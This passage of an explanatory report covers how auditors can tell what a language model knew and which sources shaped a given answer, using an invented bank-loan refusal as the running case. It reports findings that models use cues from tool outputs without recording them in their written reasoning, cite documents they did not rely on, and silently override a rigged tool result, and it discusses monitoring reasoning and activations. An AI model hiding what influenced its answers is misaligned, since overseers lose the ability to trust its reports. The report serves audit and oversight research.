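| Model | Stated cutoff | Pęzik and colleagues | Jia | Li and colleagues | Qian and colleagues |
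|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | March and June 2024 | June 2024 | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | – | October 2024 | February 2025 | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B | December 2023 | February and September 2023 | December 2023 | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | February and September 2023 | – | – | Second quarter of 2021 |

The definition of a cutoff can determine whether the estimate falls before or after the developer's stated date. In the invented series, accuracy fell from 80 per cent in month 3 to 27 per cent in month 6. FinCutBench places the cutoff at the end of the decline, in month 6. FinDendro places it in the last period when accuracy is above the midpoint between its earlier level and chance. If chance is 25 per cent, the midpoint is 52.5 per cent, and the last month above it is month 4. FinDendro also averages neighbouring quarters, which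 this example leaves out. If the developer's stated cutoff were month 5, FinCutBench's estimate would be a month late and FinDendro's a month early.

The choice of facts matters even more for Llama-3.3-70B, whose measured cutoffs are about two years apart. Pęzik and colleagues asked about widely reported events, while FinDendro tests exact monthly figures. A model may learn about a major event from the first reports but need to see an exchange rate many times before it can pick it out from similar numbers. Llama also got only 43 per cent of FinDendro's controlled facts right overall, where guessing would score 27, so its accuracy had little room to fall. When Qian and colleagues changed their threshold, the gap between the end of Llama's knowledge and the end of its claims stayed at six to seven quarters, while GPT-4o's gap widened from one quarter to six.

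The cutoff dates that developers state also differ in meaning. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for training data. Jia's result of October 2024 is four months before the first date and nine months before the second. It falls within the range that Li and colleagues got by resampling their questions, so the two studies do not clearly conflict on this model. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, two quite different tests both point to June 2024, which is good evidence that the model's knowledge becomes sparse well before the stated date.

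A company's stated cutoff can be too late for one model and too early for another, as OpenAI's models show. Jia measured GPT-5.5's cutoff as six months before the stated one, while Li and colleagues found facts from after the stated cutoffs in the later GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The two studies used different questions and definitions, so this does not prove that OpenAI changed how it chooses its dates. An auditor can't correct a stated cutoff by adding or subtracting a standard number of months.

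### What a measured boundary can certify

Right answers are stronger evidence than wrong ones. If a model without web search correctly answers many questions about March 2026 that nobody could have answered earlier, its training data must extend to at least March 2026. The test needs many questions because the model could guess a single answer correctly. The results don't show when the model learned the facts, because a developer could have added them in an update months later.

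A low score after the boundary supports a weaker conclusion, that under the settings tested, the model knows little on average about this kind of fact from that period. A researcher planning a backtest can measure the boundary on facts similar to those being forecast, then choose a test period that begins some months after it. Qian and colleagues warn against using FinDendro to certify that a model has no knowledge of outcomes from a given period.

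The low score in the invented series does not rule out some knowledge. With four options, 27 per cent accuracy is close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but a model would also score 27 per cent if it knew 2.7 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest. With 200 questions a month, chance alone could move the score by about six points either way, so the model might know as many as a tenth of that month's facts. Li and colleagues accept that a model may know individual facts from after its boundary, and Sol's 31 per cent accuracy on later earnings suggests that it either knew some of them or could estimate them well.

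The false filing could be one of those facts. Suppose the supplier's model had a measured boundary of February 2026. The regulator could say that the model probably knew little about the economy and markets in March. But the questions did not cover small firms' insolvencies, and a developer that regularly copied the companies register might have newer data on insolvencies than on share prices. The boundary also would not apply to the bank's fine-tuned version of the model.

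The regulator could ask the model about the firm and, for comparison, ask similar questions about solvent firms. If the model consistently called only this firm insolvent, that would be evidence that it had learned the claim, but any other result would prove little.

Only the date of the weights can rule out the filing completely. Pęzik and colleagues note that the release date of an openly published model is a firm upper limit on its knowledge, but is less reliable for a model available only through the developer's service, because the developer can update it. Qian and colleagues left one model out of their study because they could not verify which version the service was running. If the bank had a copy of the supplier's weights with a trusted timestamp of 1 March 2026, those weights could not contain a filing that the register published on 2 March, whatever the model answered when questioned.

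## Evidence of what a model used in a particular answer

Suppose the timestamp shows that the false filing could not have influenced the supplier's weights, the bank did no fine-tuning, and the retrieval log shows that the filing was in the assistant's context on 10 March, next to a report on the firm's weak cash flow. The regulator has to find out whether the filing affected the recommendation. The assistant may cite the filing in its answer and mention it in its written reasoning, but a model can do both without relying on the document. The most direct test is to change the context and see whether the recommendation changes.

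### Removing a passage and running the request again

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses tests of this kind to explain unexpected behaviour in language models. An AI agent proposes possible causes, edits the prompt to test each one, and compares how often the behaviour occurs in 30 responses to each version. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B wrongly stated in 26 of 30 responses that the code randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. The arithmetic was the same in both versions, so the original names had caused the error.

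The regulator could do the same if the bank had kept the model release, the instructions and the exact context. These results are invented:

| Context given to the assistant | Refusals in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| As logged on 10 March | 27 |
| Without the filing | 9 |
| With the filing's status changed to "solvent" | 8 |
| Without the cash-flow report | 24 |
| Without the filing or the cash-flow report | 2 |
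| Without an unrelated passage about branch opening hours | 27 |

The refusal rate is 90 per cent with the filing and 30 per cent without it, a difference of 60 percentage points. The standard error of this difference is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 30 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 30) = 0.1

so the true difference is probably between 40 and 80 points. The third row checks that the content of the filing mattered, because deleting a passage also shortens the context and moves the other passages. The last row is a control. Some outputs change after any small edit, and Karvonen and colleagues filtered out such cases, as when a story's heroine changed from Sarah to Anna after a minor rewording.

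The table shows how the assistant tends to behave, but the regulator is asking about one recommendation. If the measured rates are right, the assistant would refuse in 90 of 100 runs with the filing and in 30 of 100 runs without it. So at most 30 of the 90 refusals would have happened anyway, and at least 60 depended on the filing. The chance that the refusal of 10 March depended on the filing is therefore at least two in three, but the rates cannot show whether it did.

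Removing one passage at a time can miss a cause. If a credit report in the same context repeated the insolvency, the assistant might refuse just as often without the filing, and the regulator would have to remove both to see their effect. The same problem arises when two training documents teach a model the same fact, but testing passages in the context costs much less because it requires no retraining. A complete investigation by Karvonen and colleagues' agent, with 5 to 15 edits, cost about one to two dollars.

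### Whether the cited source was the one used

Many systems that retrieve documents add a citation to each sentence of the answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation faithful only if the cited document causally influenced the statement. A model can answer from what it learned in training and then cite a document that supports the answer. That citation is correct but not faithful.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model's citation can be shifted to a different passage. A model with 7 billion parameters answered questions from five retrieved passages, with one citation per sentence. They then copied four consecutive words from a sentence of the answer, added them to a passage the model had not cited for that sentence, and ran the question again. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who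 played the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary.

The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0, 14.8 and 9.1 per cent of sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9 per cent on questions about other web pages. Other researchers had trained three search agents from the same model by rewarding correct answers, and these agents did about as badly. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of roughly seven percentage points.

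In another version of the test, the researchers added the words to a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The original answers had all cited that passage, and the new answers cited it at least once in 79 to 90 per cent of cases, so the added words had not increased its citations. An auditor who changes a document therefore needs to know how often the system cites the unchanged one.

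Khan and Bhuyan describe roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions as unfaithful, but their test shows only how often a few matching words can attract a citation. Those words also give the altered passage a slight connection to the claim, and a citation that stays in place may still point to a document the model did not use. The finding matters most where several documents share wording. If a credit report quoted the filing, for example, the assistant could take the insolvency from the report and cite the filing.

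### When the context and the weights disagree

A model can also disregard what a tool has just returned. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers asked it to solve an arithmetic problem whose correct answer was 491, using a code tool they had rigged to return 492. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. A hurried reader of the log would see a tool call followed by an answer and might assume that the answer came from the tool.

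The researchers traced the answer with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each part of a model's internal activity contributed to an output. The model had already worked out the correct result, 491, while reading the question. The tool's incorrect result also contributed to the final answer, but less than the model's own. In the loan case, a model whose training text described the firm as sound might discount a true filing in the same way.

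Instructions in the context can also change one behaviour without changing a closely related one. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used two methods to measure which year a model treats as the present. They asked it what year it is, and they had it continue phrases such as "In 1960 there" to find the first year for which "is", "are" or "will" became more probable than "was" or "were". When the instructions named a target year, the models stated that year in 94.6 per cent of 351 tests, but their verb tenses matched it in only 1.7 per cent. Similarly, in the backtesting experiments with GPT-5, telling the model to assume a past date stopped it claiming to know later outcomes but did not stop it choosing them correctly.

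The verb tenses come from pretraining and are a fairly good guide to when it ended. Across 13 models that had not yet been post-trained, the year they implied was off by an average of 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method that Cheng and colleagues used on versions of Wikipedia.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer, and an operator can log it. To test whether this text records what influenced an answer, researchers plant a hint in the prompt, then check whether the answer follows the hint and whether the reasoning mentions it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models wrote that they saw no hints in a question even though a hint had affected their answers.

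Most such tests put the hint in the user's message, whereas the bank's assistant received the filing from a search tool. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, compared the two. They wrote 5,000 prompts containing a clue to the user's preferences, such as a political leaning, and gave them to 15 models. Some clues were in the user's message and others in a tool's reply. Some stated the preference and others left the model to infer it from material such as emails. One AI judge read only the answer and decided whether it followed the preference. Another read only the reasoning and decided whether it stated an intention to tailor the answer. The share of answers that followed the clue without recording the decision is

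unrecorded use = f × (1 − r)

where *f* is the share of all answers that followed the preference and *r* is the share of those whose reasoning recorded the decision. If half the answers follow the preference and 60 per cent of those record it, unrecorded use is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the clue came from a tool than when it came from the user. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. Telling them to name the source of relevant information narrowed it for seven models, though sometimes only because they recorded clues from the user less often. When GPT-5.6 Luna examined the transcripts for signs that a model had followed a preference, access to the reasoning helped it only when the clue was in the user's message.

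The exact rates depend on the judge. A second judge found more recorded decisions for every model but confirmed the main findings. Gema and colleagues also tested only preferences, and a model may be more likely to mention an insolvency filing than to mention that it adjusted an answer to suit a user's politics. Even so, if the assistant's reasoning does not mention the filing, the regulator should not conclude that the filing had no effect. A mention is also only weak evidence that the filing had an effect, because a model can list it among its reasons when the cash-flow report would have led to the same refusal.

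Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Asking a model afterwards why it gave an answer does not establish what it used. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and the models improved. But when they trained a different model on the same data, it predicted the first model's behaviour just as well. The researchers found no evidence that a model has special access to the causes of its own answers.

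### Probes on internal activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect some property of the text or the answer from the activations. They collect examples with known labels, record the activations, fit the probe to most of the examples and test it on the rest. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total to a probability:

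P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

If the two activations are 2 and −1, their weights are 1 and 0.5, and *b* is −0.5, the total is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, which gives a probability of 73 per cent.

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, trained probes to detect facts that had changed since a model's cutoff. They used 3,511 questions about who held a position or owned an organisation in a given year, with dates from the public database Wikidata. They tested six models with up to 9 billion parameters and used AUC to measure how well each probe separated changed facts from unchanged ones.

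Two precautions stopped the probes from relying on shortcuts. All questions about a given fact went into the same set, either training or test, so a probe could not memorise the answer. The main test also used only questions about years after the cutoff, because a late year in the question is itself a sign that the fact may have changed. Restricting the years reduced the AUC from 0.94–0.98 to 0.80–0.93. Methods based on the model's confidence or on signs of a wrong answer averaged 0.49 to 0.56, close to chance, because models often repeat an outdated name confidently.

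A model cannot have learned of a change that happened after its training data ended, so the probe presumably detects signs that a change was likely. Some of these signs are simple. A formula using only how often a position had changed hands before the cutoff had an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.91 for the probe on the same questions. The probe did better on facts that often appear with dates in a large public collection of training text. For facts that changed between two models' cutoffs, the probe for the older model gave the higher score at least 97.5 per cent of the time. This suggests that the signal reflects what each model had learned, but each probe was trained on labels based on its own model's cutoff, which may explain some of the difference.

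A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that the models store the signal their probe detected without using it in their answers. Their evidence is indirect. When they removed from the activations a pattern that distinguished outdated answers from correct ones, none of 300 answers from one model changed, and fewer than a tenth of the answers from two others did. But that pattern was almost unrelated to the one the probe had learned, so the models might still use the probe's signal.

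In the loan case, a probe might show that the assistant's activations represented the firm as insolvent when it wrote its recommendation. The retrieval log can't show this, because a model can ignore a document in its context. The regulator would still need to rerun the request to find out whether the recommendation depended on that information.

### Where a fact is located in the weights

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues published an influential method for locating facts in a model. They gave the model a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and added random noise to the model's internal representation of "The Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer answered "Paris". They then restored the original activations for one token at one layer at a time. The answer often came back when they restored middle layers at the last token of the name. They also developed a way to rewrite single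 facts by changing the weights in those middle layers.

Elbadry and colleagues use a later version of this test, which compares two questions that differ only in the year. For each position they calculate

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the right answer's lead over a wrong one. If the lead is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 after the researchers restore one position, the recovery is 4.5 / 6, or 75 per cent.

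In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layers where restoring activations had the most effect did not predict the layers where edits worked best. Researchers could often rewrite a fact by editing a layer that tracing had not identified, so a successful edit to a layer is poor evidence that the model stored the fact there.

Later research has examined how far an edit's effects extend. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests whether the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, whether it stays so when the question is reworded, and whether unrelated facts stay the same. It also tests questions that use the edited fact as one step in a longer chain.

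A single fact, such as the current year, can have more than one basis in a model. In a 7-billion-parameter model, van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction in the activations across layers 4 to 22 that controlled verb tense. They found no consistent mechanism for the year that models state when asked. Editing the weights moved the year implied by verb tenses to within six years of the target but hardly affected the stated year.

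An investigator also cannot assume that a map of one model applies to another. When Elbadry and colleagues restored activations at the name in the question, they recovered 94 per cent or more of the right answer's lead in two models, but about 1 per cent or less in four others. In those four, the information had moved to the last token before the answer. Even an accurate map would not show the regulator which document the fact came from or when the model learned it.

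### Translating internal activity into text

A probe can detect only the property that researchers trained it to detect. A natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, describes activations in ordinary words without needing labels. It consists of two language models. The first turns an activation into a short description, and the second reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both models when the reconstruction is close to the original. After training, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

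These descriptions can help trace a behaviour to its source. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the user's first language were Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

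The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for general themes and give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. If a description mentioned a court order against the firm, the regulator could check whether the context contained one, but there is no similar way to check a statement about the model's reasons.

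Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the training goal. A description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. If the first model always wrote "liquidation" when the activation represented late accounts, the second could learn to reconstruct the activation correctly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. This is evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording, but a consistent mistake in meaning would survive translation. Their stronger evidence comes from interventions. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made related edits in the description of a half-finished poem, converted the result back into an activation, and inserted the difference into the model.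 About half the time, the model changed its rhyme to match.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether descriptions of a model's activations reveal what the model used. They marked a wrong option in multiple-choice questions and collected 438 cases in which the mark had misled the model and 438 in which the model gave the same wrong answer without it. An AI judge then read a description of the activation at the mark and estimated whether the mark had influenced the answer. They improved the autoencoder by adding activations from more layers and earlier words, and by rewarding true statements. Most of their other test scores rose substantially, but the score on this test did not. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

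Karvonen and colleagues reached a similar result with three tools that read activations, including this one. They asked an AI agent to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, and none of the tools made its predictions more accurate than they were with the transcript alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that the first caused the second for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

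Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to suggest explanations, then testing those explanations by other means. The value of the suggestions is also in dispute. Karvonen and colleagues told Claude Opus what behaviour was observed in each of four published case studies, and it guessed the cause every time without seeing any activations. The tools may be more useful for monitoring many conversations for signs of a problem that the model does not put into words. Lindsey writes that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly, because models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. Alerts based on these descriptions would still need checking, because so many of the descriptions' statements are false.

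## Models built so that the source or date of their knowledge is known

Rerunning requests, questioning models and searching training text are all attempts to recover a history that the developer did not design the model to show. A developer can instead build a model so that part of this history is known from its design. The developer can train the model only on text from before a fixed date, teach it to look facts up instead of storing them in its weights, or add parts that an auditor can inspect. Each design addresses a different part of the regulator's question, and each has drawbacks.

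### Training only on text from before a date

A point-in-time model is trained only on text that existed before a fixed date. If the bank's model had a cutoff of December 2025, its weights could not contain a filing that the register published in March 2026. Researchers build such models mainly for backtests, because a model with a 2014 cutoff cannot have been trained on 2015 share prices.

In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, each on about 100 billion tokens of web text, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They sorted the pages by the date the archive copied them. This is safer than using the date printed on the page, but it can place a page from the 1990s in the data for 2015.

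Information from after the cutoff leaks in more easily during fine-tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions, because people or recent models usually write the example questions and answers. Yan and colleagues therefore had a recent model write each example using only words from a source document of the right period, plus a fixed list of words such as pronouns and conjunctions. A script rejected any examples that broke this rule. This keeps out the names of later people and products, but it may not keep out all hindsight, because another recent model chose the source documents and could have favoured subjects that later became important.

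Even the cutoff date needs checking, because papers can disagree about it. One caption in Yan and colleagues' paper describes the 2024 model as trained on data from before 2024, while *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) lists the model's training text as ending on 31 December 2024. A backtest on events in 2024 would be contaminated only if the later date is correct. Yan and colleagues' backtest avoids the problem by using each model only on the following year.

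Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, used one long training run instead of twelve. They trained their model on web text in date order and saved a checkpoint after each year of text. This avoids repeating the training, which took Yan and colleagues about 2,000 hours of processor time per model. However, the earlier checkpoints have had less training than the later ones.

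| Model | Parameters | Training text ends |
|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | Each year from 2013 to 2024 |
| ChronoGPT-Instruct | 1.55 billion | Each year from 1999 to 2024 |
| PIT-4B (Kelly and colleagues) | 4 billion | Each year from 2013 to 2024 |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 1930 |

The last three sizes come from *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which also measured how well the models predict text from before and after their cutoffs. Prediction error was higher on the later text, by 41 per cent for Talkie-1930 and 30 per cent for TypewriterLM. A real cutoff should produce such an increase, but changes in writing style could also contribute, and an average cannot rule out a few later documents in the training data.

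### How much ability a strict date costs

PIT-4B, which Kelly and colleagues built to eliminate look-ahead bias, averaged 58.1 per cent across seven tests of reasoning and language comprehension. Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of the same size, averaged 69.2 per cent, and Gemma-3-1B, with a quarter of the parameters, averaged 58.5. PIT-4B came close to Gemma-3-4B on everyday physical reasoning, but on easy school science questions it scored 54.4 per cent against 81.8. These results are less encouraging than Kelly and colleagues' conclusion that developers must give up "very little" performance to eliminate look-ahead bias.

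Much of the gap may come from smaller training budgets rather than the date limit itself, and could shrink with more computing power. When Yan and colleagues trained models with different cutoff years on similar amounts of text, the fine-tuned models' average scores ranged only from 39.4 to 41.8 per cent. The supply of text is a harder limit for early cutoffs, because a developer can collect only the writing from 1999, for example, that survives.

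The small models have too little factual knowledge for some uses. Qian and colleagues used their dated financial facts to test TiMaGPT and ChronoGPT with five cutoffs each, and DatedGPT with one. They report that the models have 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The models often chose the first option regardless of the question, so the researchers instead compared the probabilities the models gave to each option. Accuracy was 25 to 30 per cent on facts from before the cutoffs and 25 to 28 per cent on later ones; guessing would score about 27 per cent. No model's accuracy differed between earlier and later facts by more than chance could explain.

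These results do not suggest that later text leaked into the training data, but the test could hardly have detected it. A model that cannot recall inflation figures from its own training period would probably not recall later ones either, even if it had been trained on them. The guarantee therefore depends on the records of the training text. Qian and colleagues did not test the larger PIT-4B, which might do better.

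A model can be useful in a backtest without recalling exact figures. Yan and colleagues had their models classify 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for a company's shares, then simulated buying the shares with good news and selling those with bad news. When the model from the year before classified each year's headlines, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio (a measure of return relative to risk) of 3.20. When the 2024 model classified all the headlines, the ratio rose to 3.65. Researchers can use this comparison to estimate how much later knowledge inflates a result. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) proposes a similar use for ChronoGPT-Instruct, but acknowledges that the date limit lowers the model's performance.

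### Training a model to look facts up

A point-in-time model still gives no source for its statements. A limited-memory language model is designed to take facts from an external store, where an auditor can read them. Ordinary systems with a document store can also take facts from it, but their models have learned many of the same facts in training, so an answer could come from the store or from training.

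Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, changed the training to discourage this. A separate language model, with 8 billion parameters, first went through the training text, marked specific facts and inserted a lookup before each one. In a sentence about Napoleon's birth, for example, the lookup asks for Napoleon's birth date and returns 15 August 1769. The facts went into a database of 54.6 million entries. During training, the loss leaves out the words that the database returns:

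loss = − sum of log p(word), over all words except the returned values

If the model gave a returned date a probability of 1 per cent, ordinary training would add 4.6 to the loss and adjust the weights to make the date more likely. Here the date adds nothing to the loss. The model is still trained to request the lookup and to continue the sentence afterwards, and it can copy the date from the returned value instead of memorising it.

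*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) links each stored fact to the document it came from. To request a fact, the model uses a list of numbers taken from its internal activity, so facts need not fit a fixed format. An auditor can read the retrieved fact and find its source, but cannot read the request. Fine-tuning the model changes these numbers, and keeping the store's index working afterwards is an open problem.

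Both groups then blocked access to the store to find out what remained in the weights. T-REx asks a model to complete factual statements, and TriviaQA asks general knowledge questions. The scores are percentages:

| Model and test | Ordinary model | With the store | Store blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 382 million parameters, T-REx | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| Feldman and colleagues, 360 million, trained on Wikipedia, T-REx | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
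| The same model, TriviaQA | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| Feldman and colleagues, 360 million, trained on more web text, T-REx | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| The same model, TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |

With the store blocked, the models kept between about half and four-fifths of the ordinary models' scores. Some of that remaining score does not come from memorised facts. For example, one T-REx statement gives a man's name and birth year and says he "is an Indian", and the missing word is "actor". A model could guess a common profession without having learned anything about him. The program that marks facts can also miss some, which the model then learns in the usual way.

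Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, report a far lower figure for the model with 382 million parameters. They deleted facts from the database and asked about them with lookups on and off. With lookups off, the model gave the deleted answer in only 0.11 per cent of 12,228 tests. The figure is probably lower because their settings encouraged the model to request a lookup, and a disabled lookup returned "unknown", which the model could repeat. Feldman and colleagues stopped their model from requesting lookups, so it had to answer from its weights. The low figure is good evidence of how the system behaves after a failed lookup, but weaker evidence that the weights lack the deleted facts.

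With lookups on, the model still gave the deleted answer in 0.7 per cent of tests on the original database and in up to 13.6 per cent on small databases designed to make deletion difficult. In one case, the researchers deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, and the model found Washington, D.C. in an entry about the seat of the US government. If the bank deleted the false filing from such a database, the assistant could still find the insolvency in a credit report. The regulator could at least see from the lookup log which entry the assistant had used.

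The entries in Zhao and colleagues' database also have no dates. To answer questions about 10 March, the bank would have to store when each entry was true and when it was recorded, as a bitemporal store does. Each lookup makes the answer slower and more expensive to produce, and someone has to mark up the whole training text beforehand.

### Removing names from the training text

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, go further by using a program to replace the names of people, places and organisations with labels such as PERSON184 before training. A name keeps the same label throughout a document but usually gets a different one in the next. The model can therefore learn how people write about insolvent companies without learning which companies were insolvent. When someone uses the model, software replaces the names in the question and documents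 with labels, then restores the names in the answer.

The researchers trained each model without names alongside an ordinary one with the same design and amount of text. In the pair with 1.7 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the ordinary model correctly answered 33.8 per cent of questions on LAMA, a test of factual recall, without any documents, while the model trained without names answered 3.7 per cent. When both received a passage containing the answer, the ordinary model scored 38.9 per cent and the other scored 45.6 per cent. In a separate test with passages from a search, the model trained without names declined to answer more often.

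The low recall score could mean that the model did not learn the facts or that it could not tell whom the questions were about, since the software also hides names in the test questions. Without a document, the model cannot answer where PERSON1 was born, even if it learned that person's birthplace in training. The score is therefore stronger evidence about the complete system than about the weights. Cohen and colleagues estimate that their program missed 10 to 13 per cent of the names, mostly rare ones, so it might miss the name of a small firm. Descriptions such as "the 44th President" can also identify someone without a name.

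The model keeps general knowledge, which it needs to understand text. It could still treat ORG1's late accounts as a sign of trouble, and a recommendation based on that inference could not be traced to a single source.

### Training a model to name its sources

Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues proposed source-aware training in 2024. The developer attaches an identifier to each training document, and the model learns to associate the identifier with the document's contents. The model is then trained to cite the identifier when it answers. With this method, the regulator could ask the assistant which document supported its claim about the firm. But the model generates the identifier like any other text, so the identifier can be wrong. The model can also cite a document that states the fact even if it learned the fact from a different one. The bank would still need its training records to check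 whether the document existed and when it was collected.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build the explanation into the model's calculations. Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and an extra component just before the output, which represents the text through more than 33,000 labelled concepts. The score that determines how likely each word is then splits exactly into parts:

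score for a word = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

In an invented example, the word "refuse" scores 5.0, of which 3.0 comes from the concept of insolvency, 1.2 from cash flow and 0.8 from everything else, so without the insolvency concept it would score 2.0. Unlike a probe, this sum shows how much the concept added to the output. It does not show why the model activated the concept, and the concept's label may not describe exactly what it represents.

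Steerling-8B also makes it easier to test the effect of a passage. It was trained to fill in masked words, so a masked passage is a normal input for it. An investigator could mask the filing instead of deleting it, so the other passages would stay in place.

The model is less informative about where a fact came from. Madsen and colleagues describe retrieving training data similar to the output being investigated, but similarity, like a keyword match, does not prove that a document caused the answer.

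The reduction in ability appears moderate. Steerling-8B scored within about 10 per cent of the average for open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing. In smaller experiments, the reduction did not grow with model size. The extra component contains 4 per cent of the parameters. Preparation is the larger burden, because the researchers had to label more than a trillion tokens of text with concepts.

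### Storing validity dates in the weights

None of these designs lets a model recall from its weights which of two facts was true on a given day. In *Engram Injection*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) tried to add this ability to a 3-billion-parameter model. They trained small sets of added weights on invented facts that changed over time, such as a user's preference for Boston and later for Seattle. The model then received a question and the current time as a list of numbers, but no dated records.

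The added weights could store facts, and in one experiment the model recalled 92 of 100. Another experiment tested 100 changed facts at times used in training. The model gave the new value a higher probability than the old one at times after the change for 95 per cent of the changes, and preferred the old value at times before the change for 99 per cent.

The main test was stricter, requiring the model to write the correct answer both before and after a change, seven days after it had received the relevant fact. The researchers had left that interval out of the training. The model failed all 62 pairs of questions with each of two methods of supplying the time. The same base model answered 59 pairs correctly when given the full dated history up to the day in question, and all 62 when software retrieved four dated records from that history. Reading the retrieved records took little compute,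 as those prompts averaged 144 tokens, compared with about 5 for the model with added weights.

The test used invented facts and one time interval, and no independent human reviewer checked the grading, but the gap is large enough to favour keeping dates in a store. A separate version with one removable unit of weights per fact deleted facts more successfully. Removing the units for one set of facts cut recall of that set from 98 to 1 per cent, while recall of the other facts stayed at 97 per cent.

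### Which guarantee is worth its cost

| Design | What the construction guarantees | What remains uncertain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-in-time model | No later text in the weights, if the dates are correct | The source of each fact | New training for past dates, and weaker models so far |
| Limited-memory model | A readable entry for each fact it looks up | Facts left in the weights | Marked-up training text and a lookup for each fact |
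| Training without names | No link in the weights between a fact and a name the program removed | Missed names and general knowledge | Replacing names in all training text, questions and documents |
| Concept-based model | The exact contribution of each concept to a word's score | The document and date behind the concept | Labelled training text and some loss of ability |

The bank could rule out the filing more easily, and just as firmly, with a trusted timestamp of 1 March 2026 on an ordinary model's weights. This would also avoid the loss of ability that comes with point-in-time training. Point-in-time training is necessary only when no suitable model survives from the date needed, as for a backtest that starts in 1999.

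Guaranteeing the source of an ordinary model's answers is harder, because a timestamp does not stop the model from answering from its weights. But for the false filing, the bank could combine the timestamped model with a dated store and a log of every retrieval. If the assistant then stated on 10 March that the firm had been insolvent since 27 February, it must have taken the claim from its context or guessed it, and the log would show whether the filing was in that context. For facts from before 1 March, the bank would need a model that stores much less knowledge in its weights. The limited-memory models tested so far have fewer than 400 million parameters, so a bank would have to weigh a clearer record of each fact against the risk of worse lending advice.

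## What regulated deployments must record, and what the records can show

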